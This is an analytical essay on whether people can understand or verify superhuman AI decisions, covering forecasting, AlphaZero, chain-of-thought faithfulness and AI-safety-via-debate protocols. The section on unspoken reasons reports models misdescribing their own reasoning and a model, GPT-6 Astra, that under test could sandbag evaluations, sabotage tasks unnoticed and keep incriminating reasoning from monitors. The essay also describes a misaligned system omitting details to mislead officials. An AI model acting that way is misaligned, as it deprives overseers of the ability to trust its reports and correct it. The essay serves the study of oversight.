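### Is forecasting the exception?

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will become far better than the best human forecasters. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves predicts that they will become only slightly better. He and his colleagues studied predictions of American football, baseball and Hollywood box-office revenue, and found that prediction markets were barely more accurate than very simple statistical models. He thinks most things people want to predict are about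 as chaotic as next month's weather.

Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping salaries so that no team can buy all the best players. In the sports study, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the professionals' score is 0.13 better. Skill evidently improves forecasts of world events more than forecasts of sports.

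He then makes three guesses at AI's ceiling, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, the ceiling is 56. If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters, the ceiling is 65. If people are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from perfect chess, the ceiling is 85.

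These scores sound more dramatic than they are. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen, Alexander estimates that the three hypothetical AI systems would on average put the chance at 54%, 56% and 62%. He admits that this is a rough calculation, and the chess version assumes what is in dispute. Even on his most generous guess, an AI system would be far from knowing the future. A minister making a single decision might never notice the improvement, though it would be enormously valuable to a hedge fund.

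Reeves also doubts that we can learn much about other abilities from forecasting, which Alexander had treated as a test case for persuasion and research. Reeves expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" at most things eventually, and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. A machine's failure to dominate Candy Land would not show that it was harmless.

Reeves is probably right that a low ceiling in forecasting wouldn't imply a low one in strategy, because a good strategist doesn't always need to know what will happen. A company that can't predict which of three regulations will pass may be able to design a product that satisfies all three, or lobby for the one it prefers. A great deal of computation can help find such a plan even when the future depends mostly on chance.

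### Why faster thinking doesn't shorten a drug trial

Chance matters less to an inventor, because a bridge design doesn't depend on who wins an election. But missing knowledge can limit invention. In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the computational limits that hold people back in chess from the limits of knowledge that hold them back in medical research. If nobody has measured how a protein behaves in a living brain, a researcher may not be able to work it out by thinking harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on which the slides are based adds that learning such facts often means experimenting on people or organisations, and that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

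Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. An AI system that designed it instantly would reduce the total from ten years to eight. It could save much more time by choosing better drugs, since roughly nine in ten of those that enter human trials fail. Fewer trials would then be needed, although each would still have to run long enough to show how the drug affects patients over time.

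The AI Futures Project answers that the amount of data AI needs is not fixed. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in months, which shows that much less experience can be enough. Future AI systems might learn as efficiently as people, or more so. ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a more efficient learner might discover a lot about society from them without running formal experiments.

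AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is evidence both that there is room far above human ability and that reaching it can depend on data people have to collect. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold raised it to about 90%, so people had clearly not been near the limit. AlphaFold extracted far more from the data than people had managed to, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades.

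Materials impose limits that no amount of data will remove. Physics prevents an ordinary silicon solar cell from converting more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells already reach about 28%, so a superintelligent engineer could add almost nothing to that design. But the limit applies only to that design, and engineers have reached about 35% by putting a second light-absorbing material on top of the silicon. A much better inventor would probably make its largest gains in the same way, with new designs that overseers have never seen.

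Slow experiments do help overseers, because if an AI system has to run a trial to find out whether its drug works, its overseers can read the results too. A system that could learn enough from old data to skip most trials would invent faster, but its overseers would have less evidence to judge its drugs by.

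## Why might a good decision be impossible for people to follow?

Even if AI systems become far more capable than people, we might still be able to understand their decisions. Following a good idea is usually easier than finding it. Students learn calculus in a year or two, although it took Newton and Leibniz to invent it. An AI system might likewise make decisions that no official could have made but that a competent official could follow after a good explanation.

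People could fail to follow a good decision in at least four ways. The reasons for it may be too long to read, they may depend on a concept that people lack, there may be no short reason, or the system may never put its reasons into words. These problems have different remedies, since hiring more readers, for example, helps with a long argument but not with reasons that nobody wrote down.

### Seventeen weeks of reading

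Suppose an AI system recommends a pension reform and supplies ten million words of reasoning. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{250 \times 60} \approx 667 \text{ hours}$$

or about 17 working weeks. That is the time to read every word once, without stopping to check anything.

Current systems can easily do this much work. OpenAI's agents spent a combined 880,000 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, about a century of continuous effort. Most of that probably went into dead ends, which an overseer can skip. Whether people can follow the result depends on the length of the argument without its unnecessary steps, which can be far shorter than the search, as when a chess engine finds a mate in two.

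Some arguments are very long, even when humans produce them without AI. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles by about 100 people. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the manuscript for one large case had serious gaps. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finished that case in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages.

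A ministry could split up the reading. A hundred officials would have 100,000 words each and could finish in a day. If one part contained a mistake, its reader would have a fair chance of noticing. Conflicts between parts are harder to catch, because 100 parts make

$$\frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950$$

pairs, and nobody has read both halves of any of them. One part of the reform might assume that people will retire later, while another assumes that firms will stop hiring older workers. Each could look reasonable to the official who read it.

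Length is probably the least serious of the four difficulties, because a person with enough time could overcome it. The system could also write a summary, but then the overseer would follow only the summary and have to trust that it left out nothing important.

### Teaching world champions AlphaZero's ideas

An 11th-century reader would not have understood Yudkowsky's sketch of an air conditioner even with extra time, because they didn't know that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates and that pressure changes the temperature at which it evaporates. The sketch would have made sense once somebody taught them this. So a missing concept is a lasting obstacle only if people can't learn it.

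The best experiment on this comes from chess and uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at the game by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to people.

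AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction, $v$, in the space of such lists. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it considered but rejected. Then they looked for the simplest direction on which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every step } t$$

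Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are AlphaZero's internal numbers at step $t$ of the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, pushes most entries to zero, which makes the direction more likely to capture one idea rather than a mixture.

This produced many candidate concepts. The researchers first removed any that an earlier version of AlphaZero already knew or couldn't learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. That figure doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because it can include concepts the earlier version already knew. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them consistently better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

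The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without an explanation or a name for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
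|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. If the pawn were still on its starting square, White would be losing. The grandmasters could appreciate ideas like this once they saw them, though one described a related plan as "not natural".

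The result shows that people can learn at least some of a superhuman system's knowledge, sometimes without an explanation in words. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn most of it. The study had only four participants, all among the best chess players alive, and even after the lesson they missed more than half of the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's moves may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general, although they think this is less likely with champions, who look for such moves anyway. They checked for a similar effect in their student models by teaching some of them with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the human study had no such comparison.

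The grandmasters also had good reasons to trust AlphaZero, since it had no motive to mislead them and they could test its ideas on a board. A finance ministry that learned a new economic concept from a misaligned system might understand the economy better, or it might adopt a way of thinking that made the system's bad plans look good.

Superhuman AI systems can share some concepts with humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although nobody had taught it those concepts. The match may be weaker in the parts of a system that produce its strongest play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess program, of about grandmaster strength. It detected human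 concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the program's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive the program's best play.

Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. But the later layers might just rearrange familiar information into whatever form is most useful for picking a move, so failing to find human concepts in a layer doesn't show that it contains new ones.

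### Mate in 549

In chess endgames with few pieces, people already have perfect advice that they can't follow. Programmers have built tables that give the result of perfect play from every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. About 424 trillion of these positions have seven pieces. Some tables also give the number of moves to checkmate.

To build such a table, a computer starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards. Suppose that White is winning, and let $D$ be the number of White moves still needed to force mate. At checkmate, $D = 0$. For every other winning position $x$,

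$$D(x) = \begin{cases} 1 + \min_y D(y) & \text{if it is White's turn} \\ \max_y D(y) & \text{if it is Black's turn} \end{cases}$$

where $y$ ranges over the positions that one move can lead to. (When it is White's turn, only moves that keep the win count.) White picks the quickest win and Black the longest resistance.

The longest forced mate in chess with seven pieces on the board takes 549 moves. A strong player normally follows an endgame by dividing it into aims, such as driving the king to the edge of the board and then cutting off its escape. Nobody has found such aims for most of the moves in these very long wins. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some earlier examples of more than 200 moves and wrote that a grandmaster understands them no better than a beginner.

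The table can't supply what is missing, because it contains only the minimums and maximums. If a grandmaster asks why a certain king move is best, the complete answer is that every other move wins more slowly or not at all, and the complete reason for that is an enormous tree of further positions. If no shorter reason exists, teaching can't help the grandmaster understand the move.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, has a general name for this. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do faster than by carrying out its steps. His favourite example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that a simple rule turns into a new row, over and over again. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the new colour of cell $i$ is

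$$c_i' = c_{i-1} \oplus (c_i \lor c_{i+1})$$

The new cell is black if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose central column looks random. Wolfram suspects there is no real shortcut to finding the colour of, say, the billionth cell in that column. He hadn't proved this when he offered $10,000 in 2019 to anyone who could settle the question.

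Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved a related result about chess in 1981. If the game is extended to larger and larger boards, the time any program needs to work out who is winning grows exponentially in the worst case. Neither idea proves that the 549-move mate has no short explanation. The mate starts from a single position on an ordinary board, and someone might yet find a pattern in it.

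People do sometimes find a way to win against unfamiliar play. In 1977 the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, which textbooks treated as routine, while a computer defended using a table of the best moves. The defence was so unfamiliar that he failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the endgame, tried again and won on the 50th move. However, that win takes at most 31 moves with perfect play, so Browne could play well short of perfectly and still succeed.

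A sensible policy that people can't follow would probably rest on thousands of small considerations, none of which matters much by itself. It should rarely resemble a 549-move checkmate in chess. Prices change and ministers resign, so a plan that works only if hundreds of steps go exactly right would be a terrible one for a government. Weather forecasts also combine many small factors, and there may be no short reason why a model predicts rain in Leeds at three o'clock and not at five. People act on the forecast anyway, because they know how often earlier ones were right.

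### Reasons that never become text

Even if a short reason for a decision exists, an AI system may not state it, including in the chain of thought that many language models now write before they answer. An overseer who reads the chain of thought may therefore not learn why the model chose a plan.

The chain of thought is only part of the computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes long lists of numbers through many layers of a network. On a hard problem, the written text contributes to the computation because the model can store an intermediate result there and use it later. But the calculation behind each token happens inside the layers, and the model doesn't automatically write it down.

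In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another part worked out that it must end in 5, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described a different method, the one children learn at school, of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

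Another Anthropic team put hints about the answers into test questions that year. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models are old now, but newer models also do much of their computation between tokens, so their chains of thought can still omit what influenced their answers.

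Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of this hidden computation that a model could put into words if someone asked. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the model's internal numbers at one layer would affect the words it goes on to produce. For layer $\ell$ they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

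where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ when the model processes token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for that token or a later one. They average over 1,000 varied texts, so that the lens picks up what a pattern tends to make the model say in general and not what it happens to lead to in a single text. The result is a ranked list of words for any moment in the model's processing.

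The lens can reveal reasoning that is missing from the output. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens as it wrote.

Much else in the network seems hard to put into words. The patterns that the lens picks out never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's internal numbers. To test whether these patterns affected the model's answers, the researchers asked it to think of an item, such as a sport, and then replaced the item's internal representation with that of another item before the model answered. Replacing only the part visible through the lens moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, which made up about 93% of a typical concept's representation, did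 so in 5%.

Much of what a model cannot express deals with routine matters such as grammar, so it does not follow that 90% of its reasons are inexpressible. When the researchers suppressed the expressible part, Claude still chatted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", according to Anthropic's summary. If that holds for more capable models, they may be able to report the careful, step-by-step part of their thinking, which overseers would most want to see.

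When the model had to guess the next word of a story set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked explicitly when the events took place. So a model can use a fact to make a choice without having it ready to report. People do this too, as when a native speaker hears that a sentence is wrong but can't name the rule.

The lens also works only for concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. It would probably miss an idea like AlphaZero's, for which no human word exists.

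The written reasoning of the newest models may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more technical document released with the model, which calls the decline "substantial" and reports it across most lengths of output.

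These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something. The company found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, and reported that it breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. The tests also measured whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour, which isn't quite the same as whether a reader could learn why a plan is good. But if a model can keep sabotage out of its chain of thought, an overseer can't assume that the reasons written there produced the decision.

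Future models could write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times so that the model can do more work before it writes the next word. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning where people couldn't read it. They were less concerned that it had made Astra itself harder to read.

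### Is anything beyond people in principle?

More readers, better teaching and better instruments could reduce most of these difficulties. In a 1989 article, the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that nothing would help us grasp some truths. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if the ways it forms concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats can't, and humans may grasp some that monkeys can't. Since human minds also evolved, he thought we should expect some properties to be closed to us.

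His main example was whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We find experiences by looking inward and brain cells by studying the brain, but neither method shows us how the two are connected. He argued that theorising doesn't reveal the connection either, because explaining observations of the brain only ever requires more physical concepts. On his view, the missing property would still be natural, and a different sort of mind might find it obvious.

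If McGinn is right and AI systems have such minds, some of their decisions could rest on facts that people could never be taught to understand. But that is a big step from his example of consciousness. We may have made little progress on consciousness simply because it is a very hard problem, whereas pension plans and drug designs concern things that people can already observe and measure. Monkeys' limits are also a poor guide to ours, because monkeys don't have writing, mathematics or laboratories.

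In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understanding". One is finding a theory intuitive, and the other is being able to represent it at all, for example in equations. Nobody can picture a ten-dimensional space, but mathematicians can describe one exactly and calculate distances in it. Even if human psychology makes some truths impossible to grasp intuitively, people may still be able to state and use them with the help of symbols, instruments and colleagues.

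This is a good reply to McGinn, and for most purposes people with tools are the fairer standard, because institutions already work that way. Probably no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet the manufacturer understands it well enough to make it safe. The reply is less useful to an overseer who wants to follow a decision, because people can sometimes represent and check something they can't yet grasp. Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case.

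Deutsch goes much further than Vlerick and Boudry. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He argues that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and that a brain is also a computer. A person can therefore process any explanation that a superintelligence can, perhaps with the help of extra memory and processing power. On this view, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than we do, but it couldn't understand any kind of explanation that we couldn't.

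The weak point is the step from processing to understanding. A person could work through Deep Blue's computations on paper without learning why its moves are good. Deutsch agrees that chess computers don't understand chess. He holds that people have a further ability to create explanations, and that this ability is universal too. The evidence for that is the reach of science, since minds that evolved on the savannah have worked out what happens inside stars. But any explanations that people could never reach would be missing from the things people have explained. So the success of science supports Deutsch less than it first seems to, though it does count against the view that the limits are close.

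Deutsch could also reply that the 549-move mate isn't a counterexample, because he claims only that people can understand what can be explained. If the mate has no explanation shorter than the table, perhaps nobody understands it, including the computer that built the table. That seems right, but it doesn't help a player who has to choose a move.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019), argues that people will be unable to understand some decisions made by advanced AI because no explanation of them can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. The only fully accurate account of how a large neural network reached a decision is the network itself, whose billions of numbers are too complex for anyone to take in. Any account simple enough to understand must leave something out, which makes it less accurate.

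Taken literally, Yampolskiy's dilemma would imply that people can't explain their own decisions either. Nobody can give a complete account of what their neurons did when they chose a bank, but they can still give a good reason for the choice, such as the interest rate. The dilemma applies most directly to explanations of how a system arrived at its decision. An overseer mostly wants to know what makes the decision good, and that can be simple even if the system's workings aren't. For example, a chess program may use billions of numbers to find a mate in two, but the reason to play it can be explained in a few sentences.

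The argument that people couldn't follow a good decision is stronger when the decision depends on details that a simple explanation leaves out. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application after adding up 200 small factors, and explains that the applicant's income is too low. That may be a fair summary, but it is misleading if the other 199 factors would have led to a rejection at any income. The applicant can't tell which is true from the explanation alone. A minister who reads a two-page summary of a ten-million-word plan has the same problem. A misaligned system would also have a strong incentive to leave out details that would make the minister object.

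### Understanding that arrives too late

Even if Deutsch is right that people with enough time and memory could understand any decision an AI system makes, an overseer would still need to understand it in time to act.

Take an epidemic with 100 cases that doubles every week, and an AI system whose plan for stopping it takes 17 weeks to read. By the time the health minister has finished reading, the epidemic could have reached

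$$100 \times 2^{17} \approx 13 \text{ million cases}$$

if nothing slowed it down. The minister would then understand a plan for an outbreak that no longer exists. Being able to understand it in principle is no use here, because the minister has to decide in the first week or two.

The delay can also grow. Suppose that AI systems introduce $a$ new concepts a year into a field, and that human experts can master only $b$ of them, where $b$ is smaller than $a$. The $n$th concept comes into use after $n/a$ years, and the experts understand it after $n/b$ years, so they are behind by

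$$n\left(\frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{a}\right) \text{ years}$$

If the systems produce 20 concepts a year and the experts learn five, the 100th concept comes into use in year 5 and the experts understand it in year 20. The delay is finite for every concept, as Deutsch would say, but it keeps getting longer, and at any given time most of the concepts in use are ones nobody understands yet.

The numbers are invented, and people could change them. More experts could divide the concepts among themselves, AI tutors might speed up learning, and old concepts might turn out to be special cases of simpler ones. An overseer may also need only a few of the concepts to follow a particular decision.

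Many decisions can also wait. A government that plans to spend ten years building a power station has time to spend 17 weeks reading about it first. If Deutsch is right to be optimistic, an overseer who insists on understanding such a plan before signing it is asking for something possible. That demand is much harder to defend when a rival government or company is willing to sign without reading.

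## Is checking a decision easier than making it?

An overseer who has no time to follow an AI system's reasons might still check its decision, because people can often check answers they could never have found. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second.

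The number 8,051 is a small example of the same thing. Someone trying the primes in order won't find a factor until the 23rd prime, 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If AI decisions were like this, the argument's third premise would be false, because overseers could evaluate decisions without understanding them.

### What factoring has and a hospital plan lacks

Factoring belongs to a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The certificate for "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is 83. The certificate for "Can this school fit all its lessons into a week without a clash?" is a timetable. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in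 NP cannot be solved quickly, which would make them easier to check than to solve.

A "no" answer may have no such certificate. A timetable with a clash doesn't prove to the head teacher that the school can't fit in its lessons, because another timetable might work. Overseers often face the same difficulty when they check that a plan has no disastrous consequences. Finding one would be enough to show that the plan is bad, but no single fact shows that there are none.

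Suppose an AI system recommends that a region close two small hospitals and enlarge a third. Officials may disagree about whether to judge the plan by survival rates, waiting times or cost, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as a factor of 8,051. The officials also have no short proof to check, because nothing they can look up settles whether the nurses will agree to move. Even if they agreed on every fact, people would weigh the outcomes differently if the plan saved more heart patients but left elderly villagers an hour from the nearest emergency department.

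Parts of the plan are still easy to check, such as whether the budget adds up. Mathematicians could accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it because everything they needed to check was similarly easy.

### Twenty steps through a million claims

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to check answers that have no short certificate. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

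"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about most of the advantages of either place, because each debater goes straight to the point that matters most.

Counting prime numbers shows why a short debate can settle a very long argument. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576, which is $2^{20}$. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. Bob has her state how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 halvings, Alice has made a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

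Alice's full argument branches in two at each of 20 steps, so it has

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

end points. At a minute each, checking them all would take more than eight working years, while the judge needs only 20 minutes to follow the debate. This works because Bob chooses the path. If he knows where Alice is wrong, he will take the judge there, so Alice does best to give the right number from the start.

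To state how far this extends checking, let $H$ be the judge's procedure, $q$ the question and $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ the statements. Alice wins if she can make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good answer to it, and so on to the end:

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

A debate that ends after the first statement corresponds to NP, in which Alice supplies a certificate and the judge checks it. With many rounds, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

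The result assumes optimal play, in which both debaters always make the best possible statement. This could require unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their hope for real debates depends on the untested claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

With unlimited debaters, the judge's share of the work can be tiny. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of $s$ simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means, Alice's result for it and the two inputs it depends on, which takes at most

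$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or yes-or-no facts. For about a million steps, that is 23.

The disputed path must still end in something the judge can check. A debate about the hospital plan might come down to how long an ambulance takes to reach a particular village, which is easy to look up. But it might come down to whether nurses will move house for a better job, and the judge could be wrong about that. Irving and colleagues also worry that judges will reject true statements that contradict what they already believe, so an honest debater could lose even after leading the judge to the right point.

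### When nobody can find the mistake

Bob is useful only if he knows where Alice's mistake is. If Alice's argument has one false end point among a million and Bob has to guess, he will almost certainly lead the judge to a true one.

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. They call an argument "obfuscated" when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the error. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no factor below some number $X$, that it has none above $X$, and that it is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims is false, but anyone who could always say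 which one could factor the number by narrowing the range, as Bob did with the primes.

A judge might see through this trick, since the honest argument relies on a well-understood test and the dishonest one on a hopeless search. Barnes and Christiano were more troubled by ordinary physics questions, such as one about an iceberg. For every physics question they studied, a debater could apparently build an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one.

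To make an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. They assert the claim, use it to support the answer, and repeat with new claims. If the answer is wrong, they soon have several false claims to build on, and with enough of those they can defend almost anything. Nobody, including the debater, knows which claims are false.

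The judge can't just reject every long argument in which somebody suspects a hidden mistake, because honest arguments can look the same. If a sound plan depends on 1,000 independent claims and its honest author is 99.9% sure of each, the author's confidence that they are all true is only

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

Checking claims at random works for some arguments. Suppose a conclusion is safe unless at least 10% of the claims supporting it are false. If that many are false, checking 44 claims at random will find at least one false claim about 99% of the time. But if a single false claim among a million would ruin the conclusion, checking 1,000 at random will find it only about 0.1% of the time.

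### Asking for probabilities

One early theoretical answer was to stop searching for the right path. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with exponentially more. However, debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

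Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short path but change Bob's task. He no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into a few claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is and how they depend on each other. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They break that claim down in the same way until they reach one the judge can check. At that point Alice receives

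$$a\,(z - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability, $z$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and $a$ is 1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose that Alice's conclusion needs five claims to be true, that exactly one is false, and that nobody can tell which. Bob gives each claim 80% and adds that one of them must be false, so the conclusion fails. If Alice picks a claim and says that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 the other time, for an average of

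$$0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$$

She can't profit from hiding a mistake so well that she can't find it herself. The researchers prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't exploit by more than a small amount on average, using not too much more computing than she does. (Their first version had an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors later found and fixed.)

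For this to work, an honest Alice must be able to answer every claim that comes up, and she must have a "stable" argument, in which small doubts about the claims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More precisely, if each claim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing, for some fairly small number $\rho$.

If a conclusion requires all of 1,000 claims to be true, $\rho$ can be as high as 1,000. But if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is only that most studies find this, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. $\rho$ is then 4, however many studies there are.

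Bob can defeat an unstable argument by giving low probabilities to many of its claims, even when the argument is correct. The method therefore rejects some good decisions to avoid approving bad ones. Nobody knows how many good plans have stable arguments, so it is unclear how much these rejections would harm a government.

An AI system's best plans may also come from something like an expert's instinct. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An honest system with the right answer could then lose a debate because it can't justify that answer in claims the judge understands.

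The guarantee against dishonest provers covers the average over many questions, so it doesn't protect any particular decision. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate won't sabotage its work. One of the argument's four main claims is that the company is using the agent where a few errors are tolerable. A laboratory that repeats its experiments can probably tolerate a few errors, but a health ministry closing hospitals that it can't afford to reopen has much less room for them.

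### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

While leading alignment research at OpenAI, Jan Leike made the best-known case that checking will stay easier than doing. He argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that "evaluation is easier than generation" across many fields. For example, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and managers can assess a year's work in much less than a year.

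His most striking figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, but in an experiment, separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree and both be wrong.

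Wentworth replies with a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone who has learned a little programming can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks people who expect checking to be easier have been generalising from problems in NP, which are by definition those whose answers are easy to check.

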